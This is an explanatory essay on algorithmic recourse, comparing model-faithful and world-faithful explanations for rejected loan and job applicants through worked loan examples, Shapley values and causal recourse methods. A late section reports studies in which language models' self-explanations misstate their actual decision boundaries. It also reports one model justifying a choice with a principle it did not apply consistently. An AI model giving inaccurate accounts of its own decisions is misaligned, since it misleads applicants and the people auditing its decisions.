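# Whether algorithmic recourse explanations should be faithful to the model or to the world

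## What a rejected applicant can be told

Banks, employers, universities and public agencies use machine-learning models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a place or a benefit. Such a model takes in facts about a person (its inputs, or features) and returns a prediction, and the decision rests on that prediction. Rejected applicants usually want to know why they were turned down and what they can do to succeed in future. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a 28-year-old software engineer who asks both questions after her bank refuses her a mortgage. Research on the second question is called algorithmic recourse, where recourse means an applicant's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by their own actions.

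A correct account of why a bank's model rejected an applicant may be poor advice about what she should change, because a model can use a feature that predicts repayment without causing it. An explanation is faithful to the model when it correctly describes how the deployed model responds to its inputs. It is faithful to the world when it correctly describes what causes the outcome the model is meant to predict, and what would change that outcome. Researchers, and to some extent lawmakers, disagree about which kind of explanation the decision-maker owes.

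### One loan application

A small example shows how the answers come apart. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an applicant with an annual salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's model adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Here the total is

75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000,

so the bank refuses, and the applicant is $25,000 short.

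The bank wants to know whether the applicant would repay. That real-world fact is the target, written Y. The bank cannot observe Y when it decides, and it usually never learns Y for the people it turns away. It has only the model's prediction of Y, written Ŷ.

A common way to explain the refusal is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the model's decision. The applicant would have been approved with the same balance and a salary of $100,000 (100,000 + 125,000 = 225,000), or with the same salary and a balance of $30,000 (75,000 + 150,000 = 225,000). Which change is smaller depends on how one compares a 33% rise in salary with a 20% rise in the balance. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that it is contentious whether a sensible measure of similarity exists.

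Both statements are true of the model, but they leave out how the applicant's salary affects their savings. Karimi and colleagues add the causal fact that people who are saving for a home put aside 30% of their salary. If this applicant's salary rises to $85,000, the balance rises by $3,000 to $28,000 without any further effort, and the total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the counterfactual explanation specified $25,000. Each extra dollar of salary adds one dollar to the total directly and another $1.50 through the 30 cents saved, so $10,000 of extra salary covers the $25,000 shortfall. An applicant who followed the counterfactual explanation literally and waited for a salary of $100,000 would end up with a balance of $32,500 and a total of $262,500, far past the threshold.

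The savings rule is a fragment of a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give each variable in terms of its causes and of unobserved factors. In this case the equation is

balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this applicant's U must be $2,500. Hold U fixed, put in the new salary, and the equation gives 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The procedure treats the raise as an intervention: someone sets a variable by action, after which its effects change and its causes do not. The equals sign therefore works in one direction only. A higher salary lifts the balance, but a deposit into the account leaves the salary where it was.

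### Acceptance without improvement

Karimi and colleagues mention in passing that an applicant might raise the balance by borrowing from family. To take this further than their paper does, suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from a relative and pays it into the account. The balance is now $30,000, the total is $225,000, and the bank approves. But the applicant earns and saves the same amount as before and owes $5,000 more. Borrowing from the relative has changed the prediction Ŷ without making repayment to the bank, the target Y, any more likely.

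Acceptance means that the prediction changes in the applicant's favour, and improvement means that the target itself changes for the better. Gaming is action that brings acceptance without improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) put this distinction in causal terms. Telling gaming from improvement requires asking what value the target Y would have taken had this person changed their features, given what those features were. Inspecting the model cannot settle that. Even the structural causal model in the loan example cannot settle it, because its variables are salary, balance and Ŷ, not repayment. It is reasonable to believe that a raise makes repayment more likely, but that belief comes from outside the example.

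"Gaming" need not be an accusation. *Strategic Classification* (2015), an early formal treatment, applied the word to methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. The borrower in the illustration may have read in the bank's letter that a balance of $30,000 would have been enough, and acted on it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a less innocent case from lending, in which people open dummy credit card accounts to increase their credit scores. It also observes that most existing methods for generating recourse advice optimise only for the prediction, so such a method can rank the raise above the relative's $5,000 only by how difficult each would be for the applicant.

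### Why models use features that do not cause the target

Building a model that can't be fooled is harder than it sounds, which complicates the reply that the bank is at fault for not having done so. The difficulty comes from how features relate causally to the target. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a company that screens candidates for a software engineering job, where the target is whether the candidate is qualified. A master's degree in the subject is a cause variable, a feature that influences the target, because people learn while earning it. Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, is an effect variable, a feature that the target influences, because good programmers tend to post more code. Both features predict qualification, but only the degree contributes to it. Candidates can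 increase their GitHub activity without becoming more qualified by using tools that post code automatically every day.

In lending, it is harder to separate the causes of repayment from the signs of it. A record of bills paid on time is plausibly an effect of the same reliability that would lead the applicant to repay. A bank balance may be partly a cause, because it provides a cushion in a bad month, and partly a sign of steady habits that also get loans repaid. The borrowed $5,000 raises the balance without being evidence of those habits.

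A model trained only to predict an outcome Y tends to use both causes and effects of Y, because training rewards accuracy and effects are often excellent evidence of their causes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem. Under standard assumptions, the smallest set of features that keeps all the information in the data for predicting Y consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The last group helps the model interpret the effects. For example, smoking also causes coughs, so a model that predicts infection from a cough does better if it has data on smoking, even if smoking has no influence on who gets infected. Removing the effect variables generally reduces accuracy, and the remaining features cannot make up the loss.

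There is evidence that restricting a model to causal features makes it less accurate in practice, even when conditions change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks on tabular data in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they used existing research to select the features that clearly influence the target, and a wider set that arguably do. They trained models on each selection and on all available features, then tested them on data from the training population and from a new one. In all 16 tasks, the models with all features were more accurate in both settings. Adding features that the target causes, such as high blood pressure in a model that predicts diabetes, improved accuracy in the new population. The strict selections were small (4 of 25 features for diabetes), which accounts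 for some of the gap, but models using the wider selections were also less accurate than those using all features.

A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), finds the result unsurprising, because many non-causal features are stable across populations and improve a model that can use them. That seems right, but it also limits what the finding shows about recourse. The populations in these tests differed by region, race and similar characteristics, and their members had not been told which features to change. The theorem similarly assumes that the causal structure behind the training data also governs later cases, and a candidate who fakes code contributions with a script violates that assumption. So a decision-maker has a good reason to use effect variables, but no assurance that they will remain informative once applicants start acting on them.

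### Three things an explanation can describe

Besides the model and the world, an explanation could be faithful to the statistical patterns in the data, which are easy to confuse with the world.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how explaining a model differs from explaining the patterns in the data. They trained a simple model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict whether people would die within five years. They then used two methods to compute feature attributions, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to the model's output. Both methods were based on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. One gave body mass index a score of zero because the model never receives it. The other gave it some of the credit because it is correlated with features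 that the model does receive. Chen and colleagues regard neither result as an error, and argue that the choice of method depends on whether one wants to learn about the model or the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate attributions without any access to the model, still treats this as a well-known tension and notes that someone without access can only aim to be true to the data.

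But a pattern in data is not necessarily causal, as the loan example shows. Two weights fully describe the model's function, 1 for salary and 5 for balance. The statistical pattern is that salary and balance rise together. The distributions that Karimi and colleagues use to simulate a population imply that a balance $5,000 higher goes with a salary about $15,600 higher on average. The causal process runs only from salary to balance, so an applicant who took the statistical pattern as advice would be wrong to expect a $5,000 deposit to raise their salary.

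Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving a model cannot ensure that a correct description of it is also a correct description of the world. Researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither test compares the workings of the model with the workings of the thing it predicts, so even perfect scores on both would not establish what causes the outcomes. That requires something further, such as an established theory or an experiment. Oh and Jin write about scientific research, but their argument applies to lending with little change. A bank could have a model that predicted repayment flawlessly among past applicants, and an exact account of that model, and still not know whether a larger balance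 would make anyone repay.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, accepts the distinction between a causal model of the world and a causal model of the predictor, but draws a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that disputes over explanation have a correct answer, provided we specify which system the question is about and find that system's causal model. This doesn't show that anyone can find such a model for something like loan repayment.

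### Faithful and actionable

An explanation can be faithful and still be of no use to the person who receives it. It is actionable when it names changes that this applicant can bring about. Suppose the model gives weight to age, and the bank correctly tells a 58-year-old that it would have approved the same application from someone ten years younger. The statement is faithful to the model and there is nothing to be done with it. (It might still matter to a lawyer.)

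The reverse also happens. Suppose the bank uses the kind of attribution method that credited body mass index, and the method gives weight to an applicant's number of bank accounts only because that number is correlated with the balance. The applicant can close two accounts in an afternoon, but the bank will still reject the application because the model never uses the number of accounts.

Labelling each feature separately as actionable or not also leaves out how features affect one another. Karimi and colleagues distinguish features that cannot change, such as race; features that can change but that nobody can set directly, such as a credit score; and features that a person can act on, such as a bank balance. A credit score may rise when the applicant earns or saves more, so it would be wrong to list it among the features that the applicant "can't change". But telling the applicant only to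 raise it would not explain how.

### Four positions

The literature contains four main views about what the decision-maker should tell the applicant.

On one view, the explanation should report how the model actually reached its decision, so that the applicant can understand the decision and challenge it if it is mistaken, unlawful or unfair.

Karimi and colleagues represent a second view, that the applicant should be told the easiest action that would lead to acceptance, taking into account how that action affects other features. Huang and Grote report that philosophers have defended this general kind of recourse, arguing that people cannot plan their lives without knowing how to avoid an unfavourable decision.

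A third view is that advice should aim to make applicants more likely to repay. Acceptance should then follow, since an accurate model ought to rate such applicants higher. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) turned this view into a method.

The same paper also supplies an argument for the remaining view, that reasons and recommendations should meet different standards. On this view, the decision-maker should give applicants who want to contest the decision an explanation that is true to the model, and give those who want to do better next time advice that is true to the world.

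## The case for explanations that report how the model works

An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan is asking about a past decision, which followed from the model's prediction Ŷ. On the first of the four positions, a true account of the refusal is therefore an account of the model. The real causes of repayment affected the decision only to the extent that the model had learned to use them. If the model had instead learned to use something irrelevant to repayment, that is the reason for the refusal, and a truthful answer has to mention it.

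Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing decisions with beliefs. On their account, a fact explains a person's belief if the person would not hold that belief had the fact been different. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn, and the star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a statement about what a model's output depends on can be correct even if the world works differently, and one can make it without knowing what causes repayment.

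That settles what a true account would describe, but not whether the decision-maker owes the applicant one. The argument that it does draws on honesty, the applicant's stake in the decision, and the need to contest wrong decisions.

### Honesty and the applicant's stake

When a bank gives reasons for refusing a loan, it makes a claim about what caused the refusal. Suppose the bank's model uses only salary and balance, but the bank knows that steady employment helps people repay, and writes that it refused the loan because the applicant changes jobs too often. Staying in one job may be excellent advice, but the stated reason is false because the model never received the applicant's employment history.

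The argument from honesty is hard to resist but does not reach very far. It forbids the bank to present something as a reason that was not one. It does not forbid the bank to add advice and label it as advice, and it does not oblige a silent bank to speak. (Some laws do: United States credit law, for example, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for a refusal.)

An obligation to explain has to come from what the applicant has at stake. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases it on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and plan around their rules. Vredenburgh's example of someone without this ability is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know the rules, he can't obey them or show that anyone has misapplied them.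 The paper's real-world example is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that the Washington, D.C. school system used from 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers could find nobody to explain the firings.

For Vredenburgh, an important interest grounds a right to explanations only if explanations also protect it better than the alternatives would and place a tolerable burden on decision-makers. To limit that burden, Vredenburgh asks only for a high-level description of the rules that connect inputs to outputs, and also proposes free experts, comparable to caseworkers in a welfare office, to help people use the explanations. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reply that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Vredenburgh's right does not apply where little is at stake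 or where people can realistically avoid the institution. It plausibly covers a mortgage lender's decisions, but it doesn't cover film recommendations.

### Contesting a decision

The argument from contestation is the strongest of the three, because an explanation that is faithful to the world cannot help a person contest the model's decision. Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it, and find out what would have to change to get a different result from the current model.

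To find a counterfactual, one holds the trained model *f* fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the applicant's actual data and y′ is the output the applicant wanted. The first term penalises inputs that miss that output, and the search raises the weight λ until the miss is small enough. The second term penalises distance from x. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the population, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two features.

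Wachter and colleagues' definition of a counterfactual explanation holds all other variables constant. This is right for checking whether the bank made a mistake, although it looked like a defect in the loan example, where a raise also increases savings. Suppose a clerk recorded the applicant's salary as $75,000 instead of $85,000. Correcting the record does not change the applicant's savings, so the total rises only to 85,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 210,000, and the bank still refuses the loan. The error would have to be at least $25,000 to change the decision, which is the figure in the counterfactual explanation. The $10,000 figure, which is correct for a raise, would lead the applicant to dispute an error that made no difference. Wachter and colleagues give this kind of audit as one reason for leaving out causal models (the other is that accurate ones are hard to build). Where a company holds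 thousands of records about someone, a counterfactual also narrows down which ones are worth checking.

People can also contest a decision because of the inputs the model uses. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance exam scores and race. Fairness researchers use this dataset because models trained on it tend to be biased against Black students. One student had an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. According to the counterfactual, the prediction would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 and been white. An account of what makes law students do well would not reveal the model's use of race, which is the basis for the objection. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the model ignores race, since each counterfactual describes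 only a few of the ways the output depends on the inputs.

Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect welfare overpayments. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Many recipients had seasonal or irregular work, so the algorithm assigned them income in periods when they had earned almost nothing, and the government sent them mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their notices were wrong without learning anything further about their own cases.

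People often need to know more than the rule behind a decision to contest it. Some employers, for example, use credit scores in hiring as a stand-in for trustworthiness. A candidate who learns they were rejected for a low score may not know that it was meant to indicate trustworthiness, or that there is little reason to think it does so well. Vredenburgh concludes that people need the justification for a rule as well as the rule. That seems correct, and it means that some challenges require both kinds of faithfulness. The candidate needs a true account of the model to learn that the score counted, and then evidence about the world to argue that it shouldn't have. Whether applicants who receive such explanations contest decisions more successfully is a separate question.

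Vredenburgh also supports this position only in part. For planning, as opposed to holding decision-makers to account, *The Right to Explanation* recommends information about what generally causes outcomes such as repaying a loan, and explicitly distinguishes this from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals about a model. Wachter and colleagues also caution that changing one feature may unexpectedly change others, and that advice based on a counterfactual holds only if the model stays the same or the decision-maker promises to honour it. An applicant may still read a counterfactual as a recommendation.

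### Dividing the credit among features

Even if explanations should describe the model, it isn't obvious what counts as describing it, as shown by the dispute over Shapley values, the rule from game theory behind many feature attributions.

To compute a Shapley value, we imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time. The function v(S) gives the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The result depends on how we fill in the features not yet revealed, and there are two common ways to do this.

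- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. Fix the known features at the applicant's values and draw the others from the whole population, as if they were unrelated to the known ones.
- Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. Draw the others from people who have the same values as the applicant on the known features.

The word "interventional" can mislead because the intervention changes the model's inputs. It does not represent a real change in the applicant's life, which would also affect other features.

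Now take a model that uses only one feature, x₁, and simply returns it. Let x₁ be the applicant's bank balance and x₂ the number of bank accounts, both measured in standard deviations from the average, so that each has mean 0. Suppose they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.8, and this applicant has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. Among people with x₂ = 1, the average x₁ is 0.8, which gives these values for v:

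| Features known | Interventional v | Observational v |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing, under either choice. If x₂ comes first, the interventional version gives it 0 and leaves 1 for x₁, while the observational version gives it 0.8 and leaves 0.2. Averaging over the two orders, the interventional scores are (1, 0). The observational scores are

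x₁: (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and x₂: (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4.

A feature that the model never uses gets 40% of the credit. This violates the Dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature that can't alter the output. The 0.4 score measures how much one learns about the model's likely output from hearing the number of accounts. Chen and colleagues point out that this can help detect bias when a lender removes a sensitive feature but the model reconstructs it from correlated ones. But the score is a wrong answer for an applicant who asks which of their details the model used.

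Chen and colleagues tested the two choices on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score. Then they set up to ten features to their population averages, one at a time in rank order, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

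This result was almost inevitable. In a linear model with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional score of a feature is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly how much the output changes when one sets the feature to its average. The test also measures success by the model's output, so it assumes that the applicant's goal is acceptance, and it would count depositing a borrowed $5,000 as a success. It changes each feature while holding the others fixed, which real applicants usually can't do. The experiment supports interventional scores as descriptions of the model, but it doesn't show that acting on them would make anyone more likely to repay.

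Observational scores did better in a second test, which used a different measure of success. Chen and colleagues took measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso model, a type of regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by observational scores recovered more of the 40 true causes, because those scores give some credit to genes that the model had dropped. Interventional scores gave similarly good results when the researchers switched to a type of regression that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. Spreading credit widely is sensible for a biologist choosing genes to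 test next, who can tolerate a few false leads, but an applicant who followed a false lead would personally bear the consequences.

### Inputs that never occur

Interventional scores are also flawed because they treat features as unrelated, which requires running the model on combinations that may not exist, such as a very high income with no tax paid. Training does little to constrain how a flexible model handles such inputs, so part of an applicant's score may reflect behaviour that would never affect a real application.

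Counterfactuals have the same problem. Using a poorly chosen measure of distance, Wachter and colleagues obtained counterfactuals in which law students had a previous grade average of −1.6 or a fractional value for race, which was coded as 0 or 1. A better measure and a restriction on the permitted values removed these impossible values in that example. Defenders of model-faithful explanation can also reply that the output for an impossible input is still a fact about the model, but that fact doesn't much help an applicant who wants to know about the decision they received.

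Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, show that making explanations more realistic can make them less faithful to the model. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then used three methods to turn an image of a nine into one that the network classified as a seven with high predicted probability. One of the resulting images was almost indistinguishable from the original nine, one looked like the kind of tampered image that researchers use to fool classifiers, and one looked much more like a seven. The last came from REVISE, which produces realistic images by relying on a second model that has learned what the data look like. That image may therefore reflect the second model more than the one that needs explaining.

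They distinguish plausible counterfactuals, which resemble real cases with the desired outcome, from faithful ones, which resemble what the model has learned such cases to be like. All three images correctly describe how the model responds, but faithfulness in this sense requires more. Their method, ECCCo, steers the search towards inputs that the model treats as typical of the desired outcome. The results below use the variant ECCCo+ on a dataset for predicting financial distress among borrowers. Each number is an average distance, so lower is better.

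| Method | Ordinary network: unfaithfulness | Ordinary network: implausibility | Network also trained to generate data: unfaithfulness | Network also trained to generate data: implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo+ | 3.79 | 1.81 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| REVISE | 4.09 | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.10 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 0.95 |

ECCCo+ predictably scores well on faithfulness, since the method and the metric both use the same quantity from inside the model. The comparison between the two networks is more informative. The ordinary network's most faithful counterfactuals were the least realistic, but this conflict between faithfulness and realism nearly disappeared in the network that had also learned to generate realistic data.

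An odd-looking counterfactual can be a sign of a poor model. If a lender's model would reverse its decision over a meaningless change, a counterfactual showing this is useless as advice, but an applicant who wants to contest the decision has good reason to see it. A method that alters counterfactuals to make them look plausible hides this evidence.

### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after the fact fail to serve their purpose when the party giving them and the party receiving them have opposed interests. Such explanations depend on the method and its settings, and nothing in the model singles out one of them as correct, so the decision-maker can pick whichever is most convenient.

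The examples above support this. A bank that would rather not draw attention to x₁ can use observational scores and report x₁'s share as 60%. A bank that prefers applicants to think about their salaries can give the counterfactual about salary and omit the one about the balance, though both are true. *ExplainerPFN* notes that two models can make identical predictions and still assign different Shapley values to the same features. Another common technique approximates the model near the applicant's data with a straight-line rule. Wachter and colleagues show that, under such a rule, raising a feature can appear to help or to hurt depending on how wide a neighbourhood the rule approximates.

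Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a simplified explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could use it in the model's place. She concludes that decision-makers should use models that people can read, which are often about as accurate on data with meaningful features. Vredenburgh takes a more limited position and would rule out opaque procedures where the stakes are high, the decision imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to, and those affected have no chance to understand how to comply.

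Wachter and colleagues' proposals suggest a less drastic remedy. They want decision-makers to give several counterfactuals, keep a copy of the model as it stood when the decision was made, and perhaps let applicants or outside auditors query it directly. An auditor who can query the model can find the counterfactual that the bank left out. Giving counterfactuals also reveals less of a trade secret than publishing the model would, and gives people fewer ways to game it.

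Rudin's remedy is better for contesting decisions, because anyone can check a claim about a model they can read. But readability does not make a model more accurate about what causes repayment.

### Asking a language model to explain itself

A decision-maker who uses a large language model to assess applications can also ask it to explain each decision in fluent prose, including a counterfactual that states what would have changed the decision. But this counterfactual is a further output of the model, and it may not match what the model would have done if the application had been different. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that the two often disagree.

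In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks with two to four features, such as whether someone of a given age and education earns over $50,000. They ran each model on every possible combination of features, so they knew exactly where its answers switched. When they asked the models for any counterfactual, the models usually gave one that reversed the prediction but changed far more than necessary. Asked how a house could be predicted to sell for over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When they asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models tended to give one that was too small. On the income task, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only about 15% of the answers identified a smallest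 sufficient change. An applicant would thus be told to change either far more than necessary or too little to avoid rejection.

Those models have since been superseded, and there is evidence that more capable models do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos et al., 2026) tested ten open models of different sizes on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in size, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify its key reasons before writing the counterfactual made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons that people had marked as relevant. But those edits reversed the model's answer less often, so they described the model less accurately.

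*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. It tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case, and found that it did for 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the errors that observers (themselves language models) made without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that such explanations also make human participants more accurate and more confident in their predictions. But in the study of 18 models, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run over four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of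 not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

These findings are compatible because the tests differ. An explanation can improve predictions on average by conveying roughly which features matter, yet be wrong about the threshold an applicant has to reach, which usually matters most in an individual refusal.

Training can make models' reports about their own decisions more accurate. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained two models to report how heavily they weighted different attributes in their choices. On decisions outside the training examples, the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that the models may be recalling a stored fact about their preferences instead of observing their own decision process. That distinction matters for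 theories of introspection, but an applicant needs only an accurate report. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to predict how an edited prompt would change their behaviour became better at it in new settings. By contrast, three tools for reading a model's internal activity gave an outside observer no advantage over reading the transcript.

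Karvonen and colleagues add that anyone with access to a model can make the edit and see what happens, so they don't need such predictions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that fail to estimate what they would have decided under other circumstances, by letting them query themselves and see the answer. A bank can likewise change the salary in the application, run the model again, several times if the output varies, and tell the applicant what it found.

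## The case for explanations that show which actions would change the decision

On the second position, a rejected applicant mainly needs to know how to get a different answer next time. The advice is meant to change the prediction Ŷ, so it has to describe the model correctly. It also has to be right about some facts outside the model, namely what this applicant can do and what else will change when they do it.

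### Planning around decisions

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, base the case for recourse on long-term planning. People often need one thing to get another: a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, the job to support a family. If the bank refuses the loan, the whole plan fails. The paper cites a study from New Jersey, where public transport is poor, in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs.

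They value recourse not only for reversing a single decision but also for the standing assurance that if a decision goes against you, you will have some way to put it right. They compare this to friendship, which is worth having partly because a friend would help in a crisis, even if no crisis comes. Without the assurance of recourse, it makes little sense to plan years ahead. For readers who base ethics on human dignity, they also argue that dignity rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, and that recourse helps to secure that capacity.

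The argument also covers appeals. If the bank has wrongly recorded a default, the applicant needs a correction, not a savings plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore suggest a letter that lists the values that would bring approval, tells applicants to appeal if their records should already show them, and gives everyone else a deadline for reaching them. This means the second position conflicts less with the first than it seems to. But an action that reverses a refusal can still be bad advice, for example if it depends on a loan the applicant can't repay.

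They also consider the objection that recourse puts another burden on individuals, and that the people who need it most have the least time and money to pursue it. They reply that recourse already exists, but mostly for the rich, who can, for example, pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. That is a good reason to spread it more widely, although advice that costs money to follow will still help people with savings first.

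### The cheapest change an applicant can make

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) turned recourse into a problem that a computer can solve for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, like the bank's rule in the loan example. The researchers specify which changes are feasible for each applicant. For example, age is fixed, education can only increase, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. A solver then finds the easiest feasible change that would bring approval, or proves that none exists. By contrast, Wachter and colleagues' search may suggest changing a fixed trait, and its failure to find an actionable change does not show that none exists.

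Repeating the search gives a list of alternatives, called a flipset. In one example, a person who had made no recent credit card payment could get approval by paying $790, or by paying $515 and increasing the number of zero-balance months in the last six from one to two.

Ustun and colleagues used the method to test how ordinary modelling choices affect recourse. On data about 30,000 credit card holders, they trained several models with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. They measured the difficulty of recourse by how many percentiles a person would have to move on the feature that had to move furthest. The penalty had little effect on accuracy, but the strongest penalties raised the median difficulty from 20 percentiles to 39 and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted. They point out that a lender could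 replace it with one recording only recent defaults, so that an old default would eventually stop counting.

Another experiment excluded people under 35 from the training data, because young adults often lack the credit history to appear in it. The median change young adults needed to get a different decision was 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

### Counting the effects of an action

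Ustun and colleagues' formulation does not account for how changing one feature affects others. Karimi and colleagues replaced it with one that does. In the table, x is the applicant's current data and f is the model.

| | Cheapest feature change | Causal recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | feasible feature changes δ | feasible actions A |
| Minimise | cost(δ; x) | cost(A; x) |
| Subject to | f(x + δ) = approve | f(x_A) = approve |
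| Features after acting | x + δ | x_A, computed from the structural causal model |

Computing x_A, as in the loan example, means inferring the unobserved factors from the applicant's current data, setting the features the applicant acts on to their new values, and recalculating every feature that depends on them.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to work if and only if those features don't affect other features. The proof excludes special cases, such as an effect that happens to be zero for a particular applicant. If the changed features do affect others, the applicant ends up at a different point from the one the explanation describes. The applicant may still be approved, as the one who waited for a salary of $100,000 would be. But to match the explanation exactly, with that salary and a balance of $25,000, that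 applicant would have to get rid of $7,500 in extra savings.

The advice can also fail. In another of their examples, a model predicts rice yields, and a counterfactual explanation recommends moving the paddy to higher ground. Higher ground is colder, so the move may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

A second result is that the best causal action never takes more effort than acting on the counterfactual explanation, provided both are feasible and both work. This is true almost by definition, because the search for the best causal action also considers the counterfactual one. The interesting question is how much effort the causal action saves.

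The test used four features from a German credit dataset: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. The model classified a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a bad risk. The older method's advice was to wait until he was 38. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Following the causal advice took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, the older method's advice took on average 39% more effort to follow than the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

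These figures show how much effort applicants would save if the causal model were true, which is rarely known. The researchers estimated its equations from the data and then treated them as correct. The figures also depend on how the researchers measured effort, which was to divide each change by the range of that feature. By that measure, the $10,000 raise in the loan example takes about half as much effort as a $5,000 deposit, though many people would find the deposit easier.

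### True reasons that the applicant can't use

Lenders in the United States commonly explain a refusal by listing the features with the highest attribution scores. Two popular ways to compute the scores are SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple model near the applicant's data. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, tested whether applicants could use such lists to get approval.

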